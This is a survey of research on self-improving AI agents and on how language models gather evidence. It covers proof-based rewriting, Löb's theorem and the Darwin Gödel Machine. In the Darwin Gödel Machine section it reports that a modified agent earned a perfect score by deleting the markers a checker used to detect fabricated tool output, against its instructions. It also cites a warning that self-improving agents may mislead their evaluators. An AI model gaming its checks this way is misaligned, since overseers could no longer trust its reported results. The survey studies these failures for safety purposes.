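She should have the child if *w* is above 0.4. With equal weights, having the child scores 6.5. The realistic rule gives no weight to her future self, so she would stay childless under it, while the hedonistic rule gives her future self all the weight.

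The realistic rule is less attractive here than it was for the chess agent, because a person who ignores her future values seems to be neglecting someone whose life she is choosing. Pettigrew's rule can explain the difference. If the chess agent gave equal weight to its present and future selves, sending the command would score (0 + 10)/2 = 5, less than the 6 for leaving itself alone. It would send the command only if *w* were above 0.6.

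That result depends on the limit of 1 per game. If the agent could write itself a utility function that gave 1,000 per game, the command would score 10,000*w*, and even a weight of 0.001 on the future self would make it send the command. Unlike a parent, who can't choose how much she will love her child, an agent that can write its successor's utility function can choose any number. Before giving such an agent Pettigrew's rule, a designer would have to put every possible successor's utilities on a common scale that the agent cannot change.

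## Checking that a modified agent can be trusted

The theorem that realistic agents never harm themselves assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. A chess agent may be sure that it wants to win but not know whether a patch to its own code would help it win more games. It can look for a proof that the patch helps, or run the patched version and see how well it plays.

### Rewriting only after a proof

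Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, initial code, environment and utility function, which takes computing time into account.

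The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. It carries out a rewrite when it proves a *target theorem*:

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of leaving the present program running

The new program can replace any of the machine's software, including the searcher.

If the machine keeps its present program, it continues to search, so a rewrite must be worth more than whatever the searcher would find later. Suppose a rewrite would add 3 to expected utility but erase the searcher, which would otherwise find improvements worth 5. The target theorem is then false, and the machine should keep searching. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes "globally optimal". His proof assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still include a false one, and a machine with a false axiom about its environment might prove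 that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Suppose the machine begins with a general-purpose learning method that needs a long set-up phase, in an environment that rewards it whenever it presses a lever. A short proof can show that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever. The proof only has to show that switching has higher utility than continuing, without calculating either utility exactly.

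Most useful rewrites are harder to justify. The machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But people often adopt unproved improvements after trying them out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that for most changes to an AI system a proof is impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests seems bound to help a coding agent, but it may confuse the agent in a setting it wasn't designed for.

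Finding a proof can also take far too long. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each one time according to a prior probability that falls with the program's length. If the programming language has 16 instructions, a program of 20 instructions might have a probability of 1 in 16²⁰. The searcher could then take about 10²⁴ times as long as the program would need alone. Schmidhuber's guarantee of efficiency leaves out this factor because it is the same for easy and hard problems. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher must first find a proof that the replacement is worthwhile.

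### Löb's theorem

Proof runs into a deeper difficulty when the new program will itself act on proofs. A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. For a system T, let T ⊢ φ mean that T proves the statement φ, and let □φ be the statement, written in T's own language, that T proves φ. Trusting T's proofs of φ then means accepting □φ → φ, or "if T proves φ, then φ is true". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system which includes arithmetic can prove this about itself only for statements it can already prove:

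if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

If T could vouch for all its own proofs, it would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1.

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Construct a sentence ψ that T can show is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
3. T can show that if it proves ψ, it also proves φ. A proof of ψ gives it a proof of "if T proves ψ, then φ", and T can confirm that it has proved ψ.
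4. Combining this with step 1, T concludes that if it proves ψ, then φ is true.
5. That conclusion is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
6. T can confirm that it has proved ψ, so by step 4 it proves φ.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applies the theorem to an agent that acts only on proofs. The agent has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component suggests an action and supplies a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent never chooses an action with less expected utility than the fallback.

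Now suppose the component suggests building a successor with the same design and the same T, but faster hardware. The agent tries to prove that the successor will do at least as well as the fallback:

1. It reads the successor's code and sees that the successor will take either the fallback action or some action *a* that T proves is at least as good.
2. If the successor takes the fallback action, there is nothing more to prove.
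3. If the successor takes *a*, the agent knows that a proof will exist, but it can't check that proof now because it doesn't know which action the successor will choose.
4. To conclude that *a* really is at least as good as the fallback, the agent needs □φ → φ, where φ is "*a* is at least as good as the fallback".
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for every possible action only if it already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback. The fallback would then be the worst thing the agent could do.

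The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent's designers avoid it because they can believe T is sound without proving it in T.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle, and a second one when they have to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than keeping the present program. A Gödel machine can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they were, its present program could "prove" anything, and might happen to adopt the best possible policy. The machine therefore can't prove that a rewrite would be strictly better.

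The lever example avoids both problems. The new program only presses a lever, so the machine can predict everything it will do, and any delay loses reward that even the best policy couldn't recover. But an agent usually wants a smarter successor because the successor will find good actions that the agent can't.

### Too much trust in a successor

Löb's theorem rules out the obvious repair, which is to add an axiom stating that all of the system's own proofs are trustworthy, including those that rely on the axiom. A system with this axiom is inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the bad decisions that can follow. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will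 be pressed anyway. Since it trusts its next self's proofs, it decides to wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so no one ever presses the button.

Yudkowsky named this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that relies on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle that makes such an agent reject good successors also stops it from procrastinating, so any way of removing the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

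### Ways around the obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which produces a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. One of its solutions uses a series of increasingly strong proof systems. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the axiom that T₀'s proofs are trustworthy, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But each successor must use a weaker system than its predecessor, so after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

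Fallenstein found an infinite series of sound systems in which each can trust the next, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The trust covers only statements that a property holds at every time, where a program can check the property at any given time. This includes "The AI never destroys the world", because a program can check whether that has happened yet, but not "The button gets pressed eventually", which no finite wait could show to be false. Fallenstein and Soares can still cover expected utility if the agent discounts later rewards, because rewards after a late enough date then make almost no difference. Discounting gives the agent a reason to press the button soon, but it doesn't suit an agent that cares equally about all future times.

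These solutions are also difficult to build. According to the Future of Life Institute, a researcher named Kumar and his team tried to implement another partial solution, called model polymorphism, for toy agents in a simulated world called Botworld. They wanted to find out how hard this would be, because existing software had too little support for self-referential reasoning to make such solutions easy to study.

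Later work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked how an agent should reason about successors smarter than itself. Fallenstein and Soares call this *Vingean reflection* in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015). An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so a less smart agent has to rely on general facts about how its successor chooses. They argue that the usual model of expected utility maximisation doesn't allow for such abstract reasoning. They defend proof as the best formal model of it, but doubt that real agents will base all their behaviour on proof.

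Another response is to replace proofs with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle but doesn't guarantee good decisions. A probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the obstacle has almost the same procrastination paradox.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give theorems for updateless agents that maximise expected utility. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. This condition is also a test of decision theories. Causal decision theory fails it in Newcomb's problem, because an agent following the theory would take a pill that made it choose one box.

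Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. An agent whose utility depends only on outward behaviour therefore gains nothing by modifying itself. But this agent has already decided what to do in every situation, so it never has to trust a later decision.

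An agent that chooses one action at a time may have good reason to modify itself. Suppose it will choose twice between a red button and a green one, without remembering its first choice when it makes the second. Two greens earn it $10, two reds earn it $5, and one of each earns it nothing. If its credence that it will choose red the other time is above 2/3, it should choose red now. But it would prefer to rewrite itself so that it chose green both times.

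Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such coordination problems don't arise, and that a self-modification can change only one response and can't trigger further modifications. The agent knows its later self's decision rule but not which action the rule will select, and it must value that unknown action at least as highly as the best action available. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it almost violates the principle behind Vingean reflection. Given these assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This doesn't show that the agent's decisions are good, because every comparison uses the agent's own beliefs.

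The research note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to undervalue its later choices slightly. If it undervalues them by at most ε, it can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. For example, a chess agent that undervalues its later play by up to 0.1 wins might install a patch that seems to gain 0.1 wins, even if the patch gains nothing. To rule this out, the agent's errors about all the choices it could modify would have to shrink to zero as it learned.

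A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, wonders whether the Löbian obstacle needs solving yet. A system could become very powerful while its learning algorithm stayed fixed, and it might then be easier to argue that the system will have the properties its designers want. However, the system couldn't improve the fixed part. Most self-modifying AI systems built so far have a similar restriction and use tests instead of proofs.

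### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replace Schmidhuber's proof with a score on a set of programming problems. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and some Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent can change this code but not the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
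2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some problems. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The archive keeps lower-scoring agents because they may lead to better ones later.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the modifications. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agents' success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents added better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs, and a step for reviewing their own work. The system did better than a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications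 and a version that always built on the latest agent. The improvements also carried over to other models and benchmarks, so they weren't specific to one test.

A modified agent can cheat on the test that scores it. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that scored agents on whether they invented results. The underlying model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run, and a checking program used special markers to detect this. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions told it not to. The researchers could trace this change in the record of modifications, and they ran their experiments in isolated environments under human supervision.

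### Later self-editing agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent can score higher without being better at improving itself. They instead judge an agent by the results of its *clade*, the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports their theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of each clade could imitate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate this value from the few descendants it has produced so far.

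Other successors change how agents produce new versions:

- *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same problem. Earlier systems usually based each modification on one agent's attempt at one problem, which made it hard to tell a useful habit from luck.
- *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) chooses two parents for their performance and novelty, then pools their code changes and test results.
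- *Hyperagents* makes the procedure that writes the modifications editable too. This matters outside programming, where getting better at a task may not make an agent any better at rewriting its code.
- Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it is working on a problem, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects some scores for self-improving systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of the 60 problems (56.7%) in a SWE-bench set. A 2026 system by Liu and colleagues solved 47 of 60 (78.3%) in a set with the same name and scored 93.3% on Polyglot. The systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which method of self-improvement is better.

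Choosing the best of many agents also exaggerates the improvement. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 50% and attempted 60 problems, the best would score about 65% by chance. A system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which should reduce this problem. But if the system uses the same hidden problems to choose among many rewrites, some will again score higher by chance.

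### Models that write their own training data

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the code around a language model, while *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a system, SEAL, that changes the model's weights. The model writes a *self-edit*, which specifies training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. When the aim is to learn the contents of a passage, the system works as follows:

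1. The model writes several self-edits, for example lists of facts that follow from the passage.
2. A standard training procedure applies each self-edit to a separate copy of the model.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the self-edits that led to good answers, so that it writes more like them.

On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, a model that trained on the passages themselves got 33.5% right. Training with SEAL's self-edits raised this to 47.0%, slightly higher than training with data from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. With self-edits it wrote before step 4, the model got 39.7%, so learning to write better ones accounts for about half of the gain. On a simplified set of visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark, 72.5% of SEAL's self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it had learned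 to write them.

SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate each self-edit, because the model has to train on it and then answer questions. As SEAL applies one self-edit after another, it gets worse at answering questions about earlier passages. Its reward covers only the current passage, so the reward doesn't encourage self-edits that preserve earlier knowledge.

A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL can choose only data and settings, while the training procedure and the template for writing self-edits stay fixed. Despite these limits, SEAL may be harder to trust than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Pope, in *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs*, tentatively argues that AI systems that improve their training data pose more risk than those that improve their training algorithms,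 because current models get most of their behaviour from data. A person can also read the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to its Python code more easily than SEAL's changes to millions of weights.

### What proof and testing can certify

A proof covers every situation that its axioms allow. For example, an agent might prove that a patched program will never write outside its own folder, whatever input it receives. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use formal logic when they need very high confidence in a property like this. However, the agent can't prove that a patch will help it win more games against human opponents unless its axioms describe how those people play. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also distinguishes proving an improvement by some utility function from proving that the agent can do a task beyond its resources.

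Testing doesn't require such a description, but it covers only the cases someone tried. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 passes, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 failures in 10,000 uses. This estimate assumes that real use resembles the tests and that the agent isn't trying to deceive its testers. Jaiswal (2026) warns in *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* that agents in self-improvement loops may learn to mislead their evaluators.

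Schmidhuber's machine starts with a utility function that its designers wrote, and the Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a benchmark that researchers picked. Schmid points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that the search works partly because the agent can't change how it is scored. He thinks the missing step is a system that makes its own tests stricter and still can't cheat on them.

A proof and a test can both miss a loss that their measure leaves out. Yampolskiy (2015) observes that software may improve in one area while it declines in another, which makes it hard to establish that it has improved overall. Suppose a patch raises a coding agent's success rate from 50% to 60%, but also raises its chance of deleting an important file from 0.1% to 1%. If a success is worth 1 and a deletion loses 20, then:

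value before the patch = 0.50 − 0.001 × 20 = 0.48

value after the patch = 0.60 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.40

A benchmark that counts only successes would show a gain of 10 points, so the agent would keep the patch. A proof that the patch raises the success rate would be just as misleading. Including deletions in the score could reveal the flaw, but a benchmark of 60 problems would probably show none before or after the patch. A proof that the patched code never deletes a file without permission would be more useful, if the agent could produce one.

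Small risks also accumulate over a series of rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of causing damage that the tests miss, the chance of this happening at least once in 80 rewrites is about 55%. An archive of old versions lets the designers undo the damage, but only if they notice it. They should therefore keep testing abilities that no recent rewrite was meant to change, since a rewrite can damage those too, as SEAL's forgetting illustrates.

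## Testing whether language models choose epistemic actions well

A benchmark that scores only final answers can't show whether an agent gathered evidence sensibly. The agent may have guessed correctly without looking, or looked in the right place and ignored what it found. In *Before Agents Decide* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues therefore want tests to measure three abilities separately: recognising that the evidence is inadequate, choosing an epistemic action, and using the result.

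They also sort epistemic actions into three modes:

- *Acquiring* gets evidence the agent doesn't have, for example by searching or asking a clarifying question.
- *Transforming* puts evidence the agent already has into a more useful form, such as splitting a total into its parts. It brings in no new observation, so it is close to further reasoning.
- *Probing* produces a response that did not exist before. An agent might build a circuit to find out whether an unknown material conducts electricity.

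An agent can choose only from the actions its interface offers. Liu and colleagues imagine an agent that sees one face of a Rubik's Cube and can't turn the cube. The usual calculation of value minus cost can rank the available actions but can't supply a missing one, so a poor result may be due to the interface. To test whether an agent recognises its own need for evidence, Liu and colleagues propose comparing a condition in which researchers tell it which epistemic action to take with one in which the same action is available but not mentioned.

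Liu and colleagues ran no experiments, and none of the systems they discuss both chooses among all three modes and justifies its decision to stop. They also warn that gathering evidence can threaten privacy and security, and that an intervention may change more than intended.

### Asking questions in Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, adapted the board game Battleship to test how people and language models gather information. One player, the Captain, has up to 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. The other, the Spotter, can see the ships and answers up to 15 yes-or-no questions. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had the models play each role.

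They scored each question by its expected information gain, allowing for a 10% chance that the Spotter's answer is wrong. A question that is equally likely to get a yes or a no provides 0.53 bits, the most possible. If the Captain is already 90% sure of the true answer, the question provides 0.21 bits, and if she is certain, it provides none. Llama-4-Scout asked questions that provided no information 18.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions.

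Grand and colleagues then gave the models a program that samples possible boards and weights each one by how well it fits the answers so far. The program could help in three ways:

1. The model proposes up to ten questions, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
2. The program shoots at the square most likely to contain a ship.
3. The program asks a question only if 0.95 times the expected chance of a hit after the answer is greater than the chance of a hit now.

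Suppose the best shot has a 50% chance of hitting. If a question would raise that to 60% on average, the program asks it, because 0.95 × 60% is 57%, which is more than 50%. If the question would raise it only to 52%, the program shoots. The program looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together, as in the tiger problem.

The table gives each Captain's targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both hitting ships and avoiding misses.

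| Captain | Model alone | With all three kinds of help |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | Not tested because of the expense |

When the researchers compared games on the same boards, Llama-4-Scout without help beat people 8% of the time and never beat GPT-5. With all three kinds of help, it beat people 82% of the time and GPT-5 67% of the time, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from help with its questions or shots. In a second game, Guess Who?, help with questions and guesses raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%.

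Better questions alone raised the two weaker models' targeting scores by less than 0.03, so these models had trouble using the answers as well as choosing what to ask. The program did this work for them using a hand-written model of possible boards. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in a less tidy domain might have to learn such a model.

People and GPT-5 asked about 8 questions per game, while the weaker models asked 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all of its questions at the start. It isn't clear that asking fewer questions helped the stronger players. Questions used up no shots, so by Good's theorem a perfect Captain could not expect to score higher by leaving any unasked, though people may have wanted to save time and effort. Human pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher.

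The researchers also tested 15 models as Spotters on 931 questions from the human games. People had answered 92.5% of these correctly. The models ranged from 52.5% for GPT-4o-mini, which is close to guessing, to slightly better than people. Accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points on average when models reasoned in writing and turned each question into a short Python program. Writing the program is a transforming action that the models could benefit from, but the researchers told them to do it, so we don't know whether they would have thought of it themselves.

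### Stating the odds

An agent needs some idea of the odds to judge whether an observation is worth making. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, February 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, explores better when its prompt states the odds.

In their simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check boxes before choosing one, but each check multiplies the prize by a discount factor. Suppose the boxes' probabilities of holding the prize are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so guessing immediately is worth 0.5 on average. If the discount factor is 0.9, checking until the agent is sure is worth 0.855, so it should check. If the factor is 0.6, the best plan that starts with a check is worth only 0.48, so it should guess.

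Ding and colleagues gave the model 100 such problems. It matched their optimal policy 94% of the time when the prompt stated the probabilities and 23% of the time when it didn't. Much of that gap was inevitable, because the policy depends on probabilities the model didn't know. It is more informative to compare the 94% with the 20% the same model scored when it had the probabilities but could not reason before acting. The probabilities helped only when the model could work through them.

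The paper's description of the optimal policy is also slightly wrong. In that description, the agent guesses only when a box's probability exceeds the discount factor, so it would check in the second example above. This error doesn't affect the model's average reward, which was 0.625 with the probabilities and 0.476 without.

The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or retrieve a document first, which reduced the reward for a correct answer. If the model has a 58% chance of answering correctly with the document and the discount factor is 0.5, it should retrieve only when its chance from memory is below 29%. Over 1,000 questions, stating the odds raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293.

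The model had to supply some of these odds itself by stating how confident it was. Its stated confidence differed from its real accuracy by an average of 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a statistical correction reduced this error to 0.029. A low average error doesn't by itself show that the stated confidence is useful. The model answers about 23% of the questions correctly from memory, so claiming 23% confidence every time would also have brought the error close to zero, without helping it decide which questions to look up.

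Another task was to write code that reads a data file in an unknown format. The model could test one feature of the format at a time or just try running its code. Telling the model how likely each format was raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Ding and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Without these odds, the trained model always ran a test before its first attempt, even when an attempt carried a smaller penalty than a test. With them, it adjusted to the relative penalties, and its average reward was 0.268 instead of 0.259.

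### Judging when to stop looking

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined how search agents decide that they have enough evidence to answer. Its test, SeekBench, covers 28,493 records of agents answering questions with a search tool. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the evidence at each step, counting it as good if it was both clear and sufficient. The agents were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four agents trained by reinforcement learning.

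| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Model with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

The trained agents answered correctly 31.6% of the time when they had good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they had none. Shao and colleagues treat answering without good evidence as overconfidence, which makes sense if wrong answers do harm. But many benchmarks score both a wrong answer and no answer as zero. An agent that can't find better evidence should then guess, because an 8.4% chance of being right is better than none. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore be a sensible response to such scoring.

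Training did not improve every ability. All the trained agents supported a smaller share of their reasoning steps with evidence than the model given examples, which had the highest share at only 27%. After a poor search result, agents found good evidence soonest by refining the query or following up on something they had read, while repeating the query barely helped.

Sometimes searching cannot help a model answer a question. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models in August 2026 whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. In each of the 40 cases, a model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable.

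| What the model saw | Share of replies that gave an answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The question and two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

These market data were real, but Aggarwal also tested false data in a separate experiment with 24 market events. The models answered 37.6% of the time when they saw a real panel and 36.8% when every figure on it came from a different date, which supports the main claim that false figures prompted as many answers as true ones. The lowest rate, 24.5%, came from a condition that Aggarwal sometimes describes as having no panel. The methods section, however, lists a price, a recent change and two indicators for that condition, so its rate isn't comparable with the 6.5% in the table.

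The averages hide large differences between models. Three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8) account for nearly all of the effect in the second experiment. Together they answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel. Two OpenAI models and Gemma answered nearly every time, whichever panel they saw. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.7-plus and two Grok models never answered, although most of the Qwen model's replies were unreadable.

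Aggarwal calls any answer a commitment, even one that gives a probability of 51%. In the first experiment, only 7.5% of the replies to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. The prompt asked for the model's "best directional probabilistic call", and a client who hears "51%" learns little more than one who hears that the outcome is unpredictable. Still, the answers had a mean squared error of 0.281, which is worse than the 0.250 that saying 50% every time would have scored. But the models tended to agree with one another, so a few market reversals could explain the poor score.

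When Aggarwal told the models to classify each question as knowable or not before acting, the share of questions they answered despite inadequate evidence fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. The models could recognise that the evidence was inadequate, but often didn't check unless told to. They had no trouble reading the panels either, since 12 models in a related experiment answered with 99.9% accuracy when a panel did settle the question.

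Aggarwal also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. It then declined to answer all 40 of the original share-price questions. But when the required format left no room for reasoning, a model from one training run answered all 48 unpredictable questions in a test.

### Using what turns up

An agent can also find decisive evidence and ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. The solution was a file in the agent's working folder on two benchmarks and a command listed in the help text on the third, AppWorld. The agents used gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 or a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

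| Benchmark | Runs in which the solution appeared on screen | Runs in which the agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (varied command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

In 97.5% of AppWorld runs, gpt-oss-120b saw that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it called the command in only 0.5% of runs. The name of the planted file made little difference. On SWE-Bench, even when the name was an instruction to read the file first, the agent opened or used it in only 7% of runs.

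Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use, to check whether they suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. GLM-4.7 found no case of suspicion. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution in half of these cases, mentioned it without following it up in 45%, and wrote that it preferred its own approach in 5%. Written reasoning may leave out some of a model's motives, so this doesn't completely rule out an effect of training against cheating.

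A reminder asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect as soon as the file appeared raised its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%. An instruction to find and run the file raised it to 95%, but that instruction also gave the model permission to use the file, so the result doesn't show whether the model had failed to notice the file or had been reluctant to use it.

More reasoning helped too. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. A prompt to investigate every file increased use of the solution and improved scores on the ordinary benchmark. Adding a file-editing tool raised the success rate on SWE-Bench from 46.9% to 50.9% but reduced use of the planted solution from 17.4% to 11.3%. A designer who looked only at success rates would miss that the agent had become less responsive to what it saw.

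Making the model's choices more random had almost no effect. This fits the argument in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a November 2026 position paper, that current agents explore by varying their samples from a fixed distribution. The paper would reserve "curiosity" for agents that keep a model of what they are investigating, improve it as they interact, and use it to choose actions. Engländer and colleagues use the word more loosely, for recognising and investigating unexpected observations that matter.

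Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied what happens to an agent's beliefs in such cases. In one, an agent in a simulated household sees a knife on a table and then sets off to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 cases like this and measured how strongly the agent leaned towards "yes" or "no" on a relevant question, such as whether it had picked up a key. After acting, but before seeing the result, the agents typically leaned strongly towards the wrong answer, and seeing the result barely shifted them. The agents succeeded more often when the researchers added a correct description of the situation.

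In POMDP terms, these agents have a faulty state estimator. Wang and colleagues propose having the agent predict the result of its action, compare the prediction with what it observes, and write down its revised belief. With this routine, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained by imitation improved from 19.9% to 49.0% on familiar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that already reasoned before each action, improved only from 60.3% to 62.3%.

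### Monitoring and changing internal states

A model that could monitor its own uncertainty could better decide when to look something up. If it could also change its internal state, it could take epistemic actions without outside tools, as a Tetris player does by imagining a piece turning.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) describes experiments on both abilities. To test monitoring, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity as it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity as it read ordinary text. The difference is a pattern that represents the idea of capitals. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named injected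 concepts about 20% of the time when the pattern had a suitable strength and was added at a suitable layer.

A model's correct report about its own state may not show self-knowledge. If researchers stimulate the part of a model that represents love and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because that word has become more likely. Lindsey therefore first asked the model whether there was an injected thought, so it had to answer yes or no before writing anything that could reveal the concept. Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, and that the details it adds may be invented.

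*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) followed this up in March with models whose weights are public. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B detected some injected concepts and raised no false alarms with the standard prompt. The ability came from later training, before which Gemma3-27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the trained model, some internal features respond to unusual activity and suppress others that would make it answer no. Identifying the concept relies on largely separate parts of the network, so a model may detect an injection without being able to name the concept.

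Some of the failures come from reluctance to report. Removing the part of Gemma3-27B's activity associated with refusing requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. But both models did worse when the prompt didn't mention injections and asked only whether they noticed anything unusual, which is the situation of an agent that has to recognise a problem by itself.

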